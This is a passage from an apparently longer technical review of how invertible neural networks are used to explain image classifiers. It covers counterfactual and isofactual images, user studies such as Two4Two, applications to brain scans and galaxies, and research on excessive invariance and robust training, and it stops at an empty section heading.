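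For images, Zhuang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, with an accuracy above 99%. They projected a digit's features onto the boundary between its two most probable classes and inverted several points along the way. As an 8 moved towards the boundary with 3, its left half faded. As a 7 moved towards the boundary with 2, a line appeared at the bottom. These changes match how a person would describe the difference between the digits. The readout averages each channel over all positions, so its weights are the same everywhere within a channel, and so is the amount the step adds. The inverse turns this uniform shift into a stroke in a particular place.

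Numerical error is unlikely to explain what the pictures show, because Zhuang and colleagues reconstructed CIFAR-10 images very accurately. However, they tested reconstruction on the features of real images, and a projection may be a feature vector that no real image produces. They also show only four digits, and all four explanations depend on the features this particular network learned.

### Counterfactuals from class averages

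*ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) uses networks trained both to model images and to classify them. Each class has a centre μ in the feature space, and the network chooses the class whose centre is closest to the image's features z. This amounts to a linear readout, because the |z|² terms cancel in the difference between two squared distances, |z − μ_p|² − |z − μ_q|², leaving an expression linear in z. The boundary between classes p and q is therefore flat and perpendicular to w = μ_q − μ_p.

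ECINN doesn't step along w, though. Hvilshøj and colleagues group the training images by the class that the network gives them and average the features of each group. They then move an image from class p towards class q along the difference Δ between the two averages:

x′ = T⁻¹(z + αΔ).

Hvilshøj and colleagues expect properties unrelated to the class, such as the background or an object's orientation, to cancel out in the averages. The step to the boundary has length α₀ = −(w·z + b)/(w·Δ). Since a picture halfway between a cat and a dog may not make much sense, they also produce a second picture, further into the target class, using the rule of thumb α₁ = 4/5 + α₀/2. This second step crosses the boundary whenever α₀ is below 1.6. If Δ matches w, an image at the centre of its class has α₀ = 0.5, so the rule fails only for images much further from the boundary than a typical one. With more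 than two classes, the classifier could also choose a third class. They note that reaching the target class isn't guaranteed, but found that it happened in practice.

After an initial pass over the training images to compute the averages, ECINN produces each counterfactual with one forward pass and one backward pass. Methods for ordinary classifiers usually have to search, and the published code of one competitor allows 1,000 queries of the classifier by default. These figures count model runs, not running time, but ECINN needs far fewer runs when someone wants many counterfactuals from the same network.

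Hvilshøj and colleagues first tested ECINN on a dataset where they knew the right explanation. They gave handwritten digits random labels and marked each label with a white dot at one of ten positions in the top left corner. A good counterfactual should move the dot without changing the digit, and ECINN's did. At the boundary between two classes, the dot almost vanished, as expected for an image that fits both equally well. With ordinary digit labels, ECINN turned a 3 into each of the other nine digits. Its counterfactuals kept the stroke thickness and slant of the original digits.

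The results for photographs of faces were more mixed. Hair, skin colour and background stayed much the same when ECINN made people smile or frown, but some faces looked unrealistic, especially when a mouth had to open or close. Hvilshøj and colleagues attribute these flaws to the small size of their networks, which had about 40 million parameters, and expect around 200 million to remove them. As classifiers, the networks did nearly as well as Inception-V3, an ordinary image classifier that received larger pictures. Their error was 7.4% for smiling, against 6.6% for Inception-V3, and 4.9% for lipstick, against 5.7%.

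Subtracting the original image from the counterfactual gives a heatmap of the pixels that changed. For the lipstick classifier, the heatmap covered the whole face and, apart from its sign, looked almost identical to the one for heavy makeup. Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that the lipstick network had learned to detect makeup in general. That may be true, but the heatmap doesn't establish it, because the averages differ in everything that tends to accompany lipstick in the photographs, whether or not the readout uses it. For example, if w = (1, 0) and Δ = (1, 2), the step changes the second feature twice as much as the first, although the second has no effect on the logit. The experiment with the dots couldn't reveal this problem, because the labels were random and the digits cancelled out in the averages.

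Four standard heatmap methods, which rely on gradients or similar calculations, gave much noisier pictures for the invertible networks than for Inception-V3. Hvilshøj and colleagues suspect that ReLUs filter out noise in ordinary networks, whereas the main path of an invertible network has no ReLUs. They compared different architectures at different image sizes, so they present this as a hypothesis.

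### Keeping the counterfactual realistic

The formula for a counterfactual guarantees its logit, but the resulting image may not look real. Training a network only on labels does not push it to arrange its features so that the points between two real images also correspond to realistic images. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses one network for the decision and another for the coordinates. The classifier can be an ordinary one, while the coordinates come from a normalizing flow trained on the same kind of images. "Diffeomorphic" means that the flow and its inverse are both smooth.

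Without a flow, one can look for a counterfactual by repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that most increases the probability of the target class. This usually produces an adversarial example, an image with faint noise that changes the classifier's answer but that a person can't interpret. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "not blond". Changing the pixels directly produces an image that the classifier labels "blond" but that looks the same as the original. They instead convert the photograph into the flow's features, make the same kind of repeated change there, and convert the result back. In the resulting image, the person has blond hair.

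The chain rule explains why. If J is the Jacobian of the map from features to pixels, a small step along the gradient in feature space moves the pixels along JJᵀ∇f instead of ∇f. Suppose realistic images vary a lot in x₁ and hardly at all in x₂, and the flow maps features to pixels by x = (z₁, 0.01z₂). Let the classifier's pixel gradient ∇f be (1, 10), so that it responds most strongly to x₂. A gradient step in pixel space then changes mostly x₂, while a step in feature space moves the pixels along (1, 0.001), which changes almost only x₁. The flow's coordinates thus determine the kind of counterfactual one gets, as in the parabola example, and Dombrowski and colleagues choose them for that purpose.

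In one check, simple classifiers tended to assign the counterfactuals, but not the adversarial examples, to the target class. In another, most of the training images most similar to a counterfactual were also from the target class. Adversarial examples were no further from the training images than real photographs were when distance was measured in pixels, but they were clearly further away in the flow's features. This last result is weaker evidence for the counterfactuals, because the flow that produced them also supplied the features used to measure distance.

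A realistic counterfactual can show something that a heatmap can't. Dombrowski and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square, so a classifier could tell them apart by size. A heatmap can only highlight pixels of the existing shape, while a counterfactual would reveal the reliance on size by showing a larger square or a smaller circle. But counterfactuals of this kind show only which realistic changes would alter the decision. They leave out the classifier's sensitivity to faint noise, which is also real and which someone worried about deliberate attacks would need to examine separately.

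Because a flow gives an exact density, one can also require a counterfactual to be probable. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek et al., 2026) searches the compressed features of an autoencoder for a point that changes an ordinary classifier's answer, stays close to the original and has a high density for the target class. On handwritten digits, its counterfactuals had a log density of −120.7, against −134.1 and −135.7 for two earlier methods, though they were somewhat further from the originals. On faces, an earlier method, REVISE, had the highest density but scored by far the worst on both measures of image quality, which raises a doubt about density as a measure of realism.

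Even a perfect model of the data wouldn't determine which counterfactual is right. According to *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024), generative models can produce the same distribution of images and still turn a given photograph into qualitatively different counterfactuals. That paper is about causal counterfactuals, or how the photograph would have looked if something in the scene had been different. But a flow trained only to match a distribution has a similar ambiguity, because different latent coordinates can fit the same data.

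Recent methods still use flows mainly to help explain a separate classifier. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow on how much a group of classifiers agree, so that the counterfactual holds for more than one of them. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026) use flow matching, a method of training continuous-time flows, to produce counterfactual images.

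### Making a whole network linear

In the classifiers above, only the readout is linear. Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, apply the idea to networks whose output is itself complicated, such as an image. Their Linearizer places a matrix A between two invertible networks:

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x)).

The network g_x turns the input into features, the linear map A transforms them, and the inverse of g_y turns the result into the output. The whole function is exactly linear under suitable definitions of addition and scaling for inputs and outputs. For instance, adding two inputs means adding their features and applying the inverse of g_x to the sum.

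This makes the tools of linear algebra available for a nonlinear network. If A maps some direction to zero, moving the features in that direction leaves the output unchanged, which gives isofactuals for outputs of any kind. The singular value decomposition of A ranks the other directions by how strongly the output responds to them. When the input and output share one network g, applying f a hundred times is the same as applying A¹⁰⁰ once between g and its inverse. Berman and colleagues used a similar shortcut to replace the many small steps of an image generator with a single step, which produced almost identical pictures. They acknowledge that the image quality was well below the state of the art.

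The ranking of directions doesn't reliably show what most affects the network's output, because it has the same weakness as the counterfactual. For example, we can write f(x) = 5x with g_x(x) = x and A = 5, or with g_x(x) = 5x and A = 1. Berman and colleagues show that when g_x and g_y are separate networks, they can absorb everything in A except its rank, the number of independent directions that affect the output. A ranking by singular values therefore depends on how the function is written, and another way of writing the same function would make all the nonzero values equal. If input and output share one network, g must undo at the output whatever it absorbed at the input, so A keeps its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors that stay on the same line.

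Linearity alone also gives little information about what a model has learned. Berman and colleagues prove that a Linearizer can fit any finite set of training examples as closely as one likes, so the complexity of the task can move into g_x and g_y. The constraint still allowed good results in practice. On 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces, a Linearizer reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for ResNet-50, a common ordinary network. It also imitated three existing models that separate an object's properties, such as shape and position, and mostly matched them on standard measures of that separation.

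*Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) relaxes the requirement that g be bijective. It lets g reduce the number of features, as long as mapping features to an input and back returns the same features. The function is still linear in a corresponding sense, but many inputs can now share the same features.

### Which visible changes matter

A counterfactual image usually differs from the original in several ways at once, and some of these differences may not be reasons for the decision. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) warns of a similar problem with ordinary networks, where a picture reconstructed from internal features can contain a clear pattern even if the decision is not sensitive to it.

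One reason is that channels can cancel each other's effects on the output. This partly happens in the image classifiers that Shu discusses, where channels with positive weights and channels with negative weights both carry much of the background. Suppose that the logit is z₁ − z₂ and that a darker background raises both features by 1. The logit stays the same. In an invertible classifier, this change is an isofactual, because (1, 1) is at right angles to w = (1, −1). Looking at each feature separately would wrongly suggest that the background change affects the decision.

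The effect of a group of features can also depend on which classes are being compared. In a vision transformer, Shu weakened the response of a fixed group of 384 units to a change of background. On average over 264 images, this increased the background's effect on the comparison between one pair of classes and reduced it for another pair. The differences were tiny, at most about 0.0002 of a logit, and the work is a preprint by a single researcher. Shu also found that reconstructing inputs from features by formula could not replace the network's own gradients for ranking changes by their effect on the output. An INN's inverse is exact, unlike those reconstructions, but it does not remove the problem of cancellation.

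A more direct check is to apply the parts of a counterfactual separately and run the classifier forwards on each result. Going from (2, 1) to the closest boundary point, about (1.17, 1.36), changes both numbers. Changing only x₁ raises the logit from −3 to −0.36, while changing only x₂ raises it to −2.64, so most of the effect comes from x₁. The two effects add up to exactly 3 because the logit is a sum of one term for each number. The parts of a photograph usually interact, so their separate effects may not add up to the total. For the lipstick classifier, the equivalent test would be to alter the eyes and cheeks but not the lips, and see whether the answer changes.

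## Do these explanations help people see what a model relies on?

If most of the smiling faces in a classifier's training photographs carry a watermark, the classifier may learn to rely on the watermark instead of the smile. A counterfactual can expose this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a counterfactual for the answer "smiling" in which the mouth stayed the same and the watermark became more opaque. Researchers can test whether people draw the right conclusions from such pictures only if they know what the model relies on, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs.

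*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) therefore introduces a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four in a row for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. The program also separately controls the animal's colour, the background colour, the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres) and the posture. In a trial where 30 people looked at images sorted by a classifier's score, 83% saw that leg position mattered, but only 43% noticed that the classifier also used colour.

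### What the classifier relied on

For their larger study, Sixt and colleagues measured leg position on a scale from 0 to 1. Peekies had values up to 0.52 and Stretchies had values from 0.48 up, so leg position didn't indicate the class between 0.48 and 0.52. In and near that range, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so learning colour could help the classifier tell them apart. Block shape also correlated with class, but only in animals whose legs were enough to identify them. Background and posture were unrelated to class.

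The classifier was an INN with 96.7% test accuracy. A model trained on biased data is not necessarily biased, so Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and reran the classifier.

| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
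| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Turning the animal | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Bending the animal | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logit that a straight line can explain. It is high if changing the attribute in one direction consistently favours one class. The study counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. That division makes sense for R² but not for the size of the effect, because turning the animal changed the logit more than changing its blocks did.

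### Counterfactuals, a sorted grid and concepts

Sixt and colleagues preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data. They predicted that counterfactuals would work better than a plain grid of images, and that automatically found concepts would work worse.

They recruited 240 people online, none of whom had taken part in their earlier studies with the animals, and assigned 80 to each explanation. Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. The grid showed 50 images in five columns, from "very certain for Peeky" to "very certain for Stretchy". The counterfactuals had the same layout, but each row showed one animal, altered to produce the logit for each column. The concepts were patterns of activity in a middle layer of the network. Each row showed images in which one pattern was strong, with the region where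 it occurred highlighted.

Participants then judged each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant and gave a reason. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written reasons were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, leaving 192.

| Correct answers | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Grid (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |
| Leg position | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
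| Animal colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |

People with counterfactuals answered about 4.2 of the five questions correctly, and people with the grid answered about 4.0. A gap this large would not be unusual if the two explanations worked equally well (P = 0.441). The predicted advantage did not appear, although this does not prove that the explanations are equally effective.

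Even the small gap is hard to interpret. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 43 people used the same kind of grid and got 73.4% right, so two groups given the same kind of explanation differed by twice that gap. The researchers also excluded 18 people from the counterfactual group and 9 from the grid group. If the excluded people understood less than the others, removing more of them from the counterfactual group would make the counterfactuals look better.

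With concepts, participants did worse than the 50% they would have got by guessing. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, and participants could not tell whether the highlighting referred to its colour, shape or rotation. About four in five also judged the background relevant.

In the comparisons by attribute, counterfactuals helped with legs (P < 0.001) and colour (P = 0.033) and hurt with background (P = 0.033). Shape and posture showed no significant difference. Sixt and colleagues corrected these comparisons for multiple testing but did not preregister them, so they are better treated as leads for another study.

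The participants' written reasons suggest that colour was difficult because many of them expected a relevant attribute to separate the classes without exception. A few blue Stretchies therefore convinced them that colour didn't matter. A row of counterfactuals probably makes the tendency easier to see, because the same animal becomes bluer as the model's answer moves towards Peeky.

### Were the background changes misleading?

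Thirteen of the 62 people shown counterfactuals wrongly said the background was relevant, compared with three of the 71 shown the grid. In the counterfactual group, 29 people wrote that the background didn't change. Another 21 noticed a change; 12 of them took it as a sign of relevance, and 9 thought it was too slight to matter.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed that the background changed by training a second network to read the attributes from an image and applying it to the counterfactuals. Along a row, the background changed by 0.045 on average and leg position by 0.662, both on scales of roughly 0 to 1. The background change varied a lot between rows, with a standard deviation of 0.044, so some participants may have noticed it only in certain rows.

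The classifier may still respond to the background, but differently in each image. A redder background might raise the logit for one animal and lower it for another. A counterfactual that changes the background would then be correct, even though there is no overall tendency and R² is close to zero. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that counterfactuals can exploit such local quirks, which reveal little about the classifier's general behavior.

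But a counterfactual can also change the background when the classifier ignores it. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, leg position l and background b. Let the features be (b + 0.1l, l) and the logit be the second feature. To raise the logit by 1, the counterfactual raises the second feature by 1 and keeps the first fixed. This raises l by 1, so b has to fall by 0.1 to keep b + 0.1l the same, although b has no effect on the logit.

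We can't tell these two cases apart from the published measurements, because those used random background changes rather than the particular changes in the counterfactuals. A direct test would be to draw the original animal with only its background changed to the counterfactual's, then run the classifier on it. The effect would probably be small. Two random backgrounds differ by about 0.3 on average, and swapping them typically moved the logit by about 0.5. If the effect is roughly proportional, a change of 0.045 would move the logit by less than 0.1. So the pictures may have shown a real dependence, but they still misled the people who took any visible change as a reason for the decision.

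Judging a feature's importance by how much it changed would not have been reliable either. Block shape changed almost as much as leg position along the rows (0.624 against 0.662), but its typical effect on the logit was less than a quarter as large. This is probably because the network also learned to model the images, in which round blocks tend to go with a Stretchy's legs. The study could not detect whether people overestimated the importance of shape, because they only had to call it relevant or irrelevant.

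### Other experiments with people

Showing what a classifier ignores might prevent some of these mistakes. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) tested "alterfactuals", which change the irrelevant features of an image as much as possible while keeping the classifier's answer and the image's distance from the decision boundary the same. Alterfactuals are similar to isofactuals, but a separate generative network produced them, and they met these conditions only approximately. The classifier distinguished ankle boots from sneakers, and 131 people predicted its answers for eight images.

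People who saw alterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers better than those who saw counterfactuals (P = 0.042) or no explanation (P = 0.002). People who saw both kinds also did better than those who saw only counterfactuals. However, participants had to predict the label of the same image they saw the explanation for. Since an alterfactual has the same label as the original, a boot that the classifier mistook for a sneaker could come with an alterfactual that looked like a sneaker, which would reveal the answer. When participants rated which features mattered, a task closer to the one with the animals, the groups did not differ significantly.

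Colin et al. (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested heatmaps and similar methods on 1,150 people and found that the methods' usefulness varied widely across three realistic tasks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of these experiments, adds that people who saw an uninformative heatmap predicted the classifier's answers less well than people who saw no explanation.

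The animal task was also easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the questions named the attributes to consider. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a study of 200 people in which only one of two groups was warned about possible spurious signals. The same design could test whether counterfactuals from an INN help people notice a flaw that nobody has mentioned to them.

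In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals for tabular data, including how satisfying they found them. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for understanding, since Mertes and colleagues found no difference in satisfaction between explanations that differed in how well they helped people predict. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) instead measured how well people predicted the classifier's output as the match between a heatmap and the region that determined the answer varied from 55% to 100%. A similar experiment with counterfactuals could test whether it matters to users that an INN's inverse is exact.

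### Brain scans

Applied work rarely has a known right answer like the one for the animals. *Invertible Network for Classification and Biomarker Selection for ASD* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2019) used an INN to look for biomarkers, or measurable signs, of autism spectrum disorder (ASD). The data were brain scans of 530 people with autism and 505 without. The input for each person was the 19,900 pairwise correlations in activity among 200 brain regions. The classifier was right 71% of the time, about the same as an earlier deep network at 70%.

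They averaged the importance of each connection over the dataset. They then plotted the explanation x − x_p, the difference between an input and its projection onto the decision boundary, for the three most important connections. The explanations separated the two groups, while the raw values of these connections did not.

This separation is weaker evidence than it looks. For a linear classifier with weights w,

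x − x_p = f(x) · w/|w|²,

so the explanation for each connection is just the logit multiplied by a constant. Any connection with a nonzero weight would separate the groups exactly as well as the classifier does. The formula doesn't hold exactly for a nonlinear network, but the explanation still depends on which side of the boundary the input lies.

Zhuang and colleagues also compared their results with earlier research and found that the 20 most important connections involved several regions already linked to autism, including the superior temporal gyrus and the frontal cortex. This is a loose check, because a random selection of connections would probably also involve some of these regions. Twenty connections can involve up to 40 of the 200 regions, and the frontal cortex is a large part of the brain. For another region, the insular cortex, they cite a study of mice.

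Their strongest check used scores that the classifier had not seen, which measured the severity of social difficulties. A linear model predicted these scores better from the top 10% of connections than from all of them. The correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.14 to 0.18 for the total score and from −0.03 to 0.20 for the motivation score. But they had chosen the connections using the entire dataset, including the people on whom they tested the predictions, which can make the results look too good. A random forest's top 10% did worse, but a different model also made those predictions, so the choice of connections may not explain the difference.

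### Galaxies

Cao, Krieger and colleagues (2024), in *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation*, classified 17,736 images of galaxies into ten shapes. An ordinary encoder compresses each image to 32 numbers, and an invertible network uses 24 of them to classify the galaxy. To produce a counterfactual, an ordinary decoder turns the features recovered by inversion into a picture, so the exact inverse is guaranteed for the 24 numbers but not for the picture.

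About 80% of the answers matched the labels from the Galaxy Zoo project, but only 41% did for disturbed galaxies. The researchers judged the counterfactuals by eye. Round galaxies became longer when the target was "cigar-shaped", and the central bulge distinguished the two kinds of galaxy seen edge-on. These changes fit the definitions of the classes, so they are plausible, but the classifier may also rely on something else.

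Cao and colleagues conclude from the unchanged backgrounds that the encoder correctly separates what matters for the class from what doesn't. However, they made the displayed images by adding the difference between two decoded pictures to the original photograph. If the decoder can't reproduce a background detail, that detail is missing from both decoded pictures, so it stays unchanged in the displayed image whether or not the classifier uses it.

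The counterfactuals for the different kinds of spiral galaxy look very similar, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the loss of fine structure during compression. They report a similarity of 0.96 out of 1 between counterfactuals and originals, but this measure can't reveal the problem, because a counterfactual that fails to change the spiral arms also scores highly.

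## What can invertibility reveal about the information a classifier ignores?

An isofactual changes an image without changing its logits, but someone has to choose the direction of the change. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) took the change from a second image. They kept the logits of one image, replaced all its other features with those of another, and ran the network backwards. In their experiments, the result looked like the second image, so the classifier was ignoring details that identify the object, not only irrelevant ones such as the slant of a digit.

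### Exchanging the ignored features

Their fully invertible RevNet is a bijective network F. With C classes, C of its outputs are the logits, z_s, and the rest are the nuisance variables, z_n, which the readout does not use. For a digit of 28 × 28 pixels and ten classes, this gives 10 logits and 774 nuisance variables.

Suppose the network turns image A into (s_A, n_A) and image B into (s_B, n_B). The exchanged image is

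x′ = F⁻¹(s_A, n_B).

Because F is bijective, some input has exactly these features, and the inverse computes it. Running the network forwards on x′ therefore gives (s_A, n_B) again. The readout uses only s_A, so x′ gets the same score as A for every class, apart from rounding errors.

In the toy classifier with features (x₁, x₂ − x₁²), the logit is the second feature and the nuisance variable is the first. The input (2, 1) has the features (2, −3), and (1, 4) has the features (1, 3). Combining the logit of (2, 1) with the nuisance variable of (1, 4) gives the features (1, −3), which the inverse maps to the input (1, −2). Its logit is −2 − 1² = −3, the same as that of (2, 1).

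Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call this metameric sampling. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart.

### Spheres, digits and photographs

They first trained a network to classify points as lying on one of two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 10. After training on 500,000 points, the network was 100% accurate. Yet they could move a point from one sphere to the other without changing its logits, by changing only the nuisance variables.

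A classifier that ignores one of the 100 coordinates shows how this is possible. Suppose it adds up the squares of the other 99 and answers "inner" if the sum is below 25. For a point on the inner sphere, the sum is at most 1. For a point on the outer sphere, all 100 squares add up to 100, so the classifier is wrong only if the square of the ignored coordinate exceeds 75. That square is 1 on average and exceeds 75 with a probability of about 10⁻³¹, so no realistic test would find an error. But if the ignored coordinate of any inner point is increased until the point is on the outer sphere, the classifier still answers "inner".

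On handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the exchanged images looked like the ones that had supplied the nuisance variables. The 774 nuisance variables naturally determine more of a digit's appearance than the 10 logits, which don't need to record stroke thickness or position. Surprisingly, the nuisance variables also determined which digit a person would see.

Ordinary image classifiers can have this weakness too. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues ran an approximate version of the experiment on one, ResNet-152. Since it has no inverse, they adjusted the pixels of one photograph over 3,000 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between its 1,000 logits and those of a photograph of something else. The logits nearly matched, although the pictures still showed different things.

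Such an image looks completely different from A but has the same logits, which suggests that the classifier is too invariant. It also looks much like B but has very different logits, so it can equally be described as an ordinary adversarial example, to which the classifier is too sensitive. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that finding an example of excessive invariance is trivial if only the final answer has to stay the same and the change can be of any size. Given an image of an 8, an image of any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 will do. Matching every logit is a stricter requirement, but both descriptions still apply to an image that meets it.

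### Class information outside the logits

The mutual information I(y; x) is the number of bits by which knowing the image x reduces the uncertainty about its label y. For ten equally common digits, it is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An invertible network loses nothing, so its features contain exactly as much information about the label as the image does, and the chain rule of information theory splits the total in two:

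I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term is the information the nuisance variables add about the label once the logits are known. If the logits determine the label, this term is zero, but the nuisance variables can still contain a second copy of the same information. For example, if the label is a fair coin flip and both z_s and z_n record it, each provides one bit on its own, but z_n adds nothing once z_s is known.

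Standard training does nothing to remove the copy. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. That probability depends only on z_s, so the contents of the nuisance variables don't affect the loss.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues measured how much class information their digit network's readout ignored by training a separate classifier on the nuisance variables. It misclassified 0.34% of the test images, compared with 0.39% for the network's own logits. The ignored variables were therefore about as good for recognising digits as the logits were.

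### A loss that penalises the copy

Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, adds this kind of nuisance classifier to the training itself:

L = CE(y, z_s) − CE(y, D(z_n)).

CE is the cross-entropy, and D is the nuisance classifier. Training adjusts F to minimise L and adjusts D to maximise it, so D learns to find class information in z_n while F learns to keep it out. Training also includes a likelihood term of the kind used for normalizing flows.

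An invertible network has to keep the shape of the digit somewhere in its features, so it can't defeat the nuisance classifier by discarding the shape, as an ordinary network could. The hope is that the information will move into the logits instead.

The accompanying theorem concerns a change from the training images to a new, adversarial distribution. It rests on an identity for the term that the nuisance variables add:

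I(y; z_n | z_s) = I(y; z_n) + I(z_s; z_n | y) − I(z_s; z_n).

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues assume that training has made I(y; z_n) zero and that the new distribution doesn't increase it. They also assume that there is no synergy, meaning that I(z_s; z_n | y) is no larger than I(z_s; z_n) on the new images. The right-hand side then can't be positive, and since information is never negative, the nuisance variables add nothing. The logits therefore contain all the label information in the new images. (The theorem as stated equates the information in the logits with that in the training images, but the proof establishes equality only for the new ones.)

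The loss can't guarantee that the assumption about synergy holds. Suppose every training image contains a mark m and a shape s, each of which identifies the digit, so that m = s = y. A network could use m for its logits and store the difference m − s, modulo ten, in its nuisance variables. During training the difference is always 0, so the nuisance variables carry no class information and the loss is optimal. If the marks later become random, the classifier is wrong nine times in ten because its logits still depend on them. The difference alone still gives no information about the digit, so the nuisance classifier can't detect that the network has kept this information, but the shape, and therefore the digit, can be recovered from the difference and the mark together.

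In practice, training did not meet the theorem's starting assumption either. With the new loss, the nuisance classifier's error on digits rose from 0.34% to 27.70%, while the error of the logits was almost unchanged at 0.38%. That is a large improvement, but guessing would give an error of about 90%. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, implies that the nuisance variables still held at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits that identify a digit.

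The researchers then tested whether the loss makes a classifier rely less on shortcuts. In two variants of the digit dataset, the training images contained an extra clue to the label, either a binary mark or a background texture. In the test images, the clue no longer matched the digit.

| Network and loss | Error with binary mark | Error with texture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
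| Fully invertible RevNet, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

They report a gain of up to 38%, but that figure compares an invertible network with an ordinary one. For the same architecture, the new loss reduced the error by about 22 percentage points with the mark and 14 with the texture. These gains are still substantial, and are better evidence of practical value than the exchanged images because the test images are recognisable digits. But an error of 60% on a task as easy as reading digits shows that the network still relied heavily on the texture.

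### Would the classifier ever meet such an image?

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues state an important condition themselves. Exchanged images follow the distribution of real images only if the logits and nuisance variables are statistically independent, that is, if

P(z_s, z_n) = P(z_s) P(z_n).

Their digit network trained with cross-entropy violates this condition. The digit can be predicted more than 99% of the time from either the logits or the nuisance variables alone, so the logits of a 3 almost never occur with the nuisance variables of a 7. The test set, on which the classifier's error is only 0.39%, would contain practically no images that combine them.

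The image is still a correct example of what the classifier computes. It matters if someone can choose the inputs, or if features that used to go together no longer do. It is weak evidence about how often the classifier will fail on ordinary digits, just as the point with one very large coordinate is weak evidence about random points on the outer sphere.

As with counterfactuals, the appearance of an exchanged image depends on the choice of coordinates. If the toy classifier's nuisance variable is z₁ + z₂ instead of z₁, its value for (1, 4) is 4. Combining this with the logit −3 gives z₁ = 7 and the input (7, 46), not (1, −2). It is still a fact about the classifier that some image looks like B and has the logits of A, but whether the nuisance variables "contain" the appearance of B depends on the features that this network happened to learn.

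### Robust training can increase invariance

Tramèr and colleagues avoid the problem of unlimited changes by looking for the smallest change to an image that makes people see a different digit but leaves the classifier's answer the same. This matters for classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, because that training usually teaches them to give the same answer whenever the change to an image stays within a fixed numerical limit. If the limit is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, the training teaches the classifier to ignore the difference. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 paper by Jacobsen and others, had already reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes.

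To find such changes automatically, Tramèr and colleagues searched for the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and made the original more like it. In one version, they kept only the groups of changed pixels needed to change the digit. Forty people labelled the results. For 55 of 100 images, at least 70% of the image's labellers agreed on a new digit, although a typical successful change affected only about 25 pixels. On the images where people had changed their answer, an ordinary classifier agreed with them 80% of the time, while five robust classifiers agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. Some of these five were trained for a different kind of change, so the comparison does not test their specific guarantees.

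A classifier with a mathematical guarantee did no better. Its developers had proved that for 87% of test images, its answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 automatically altered images within this limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it matched people's labels on 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of this size never change which digit people see.

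Such a classifier can still score well on normal test images if the dataset contains a feature that predicts the label without defining it. In the digit dataset, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good indicator of an 8 and remains one under changes of 0.4. Rotating and shifting the training images made the robust classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

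Tramèr and colleagues also mention an earlier, contrasting finding that, for robust classifiers, it is hard to find two images that look different to people but have nearly the same logits. A classifier's final answer can therefore be too invariant to small, meaningful changes even when its logits still differ between images that look very different. Exchanging nuisance variables tests for invariance only in the logits.

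### The same question for ordinary networks

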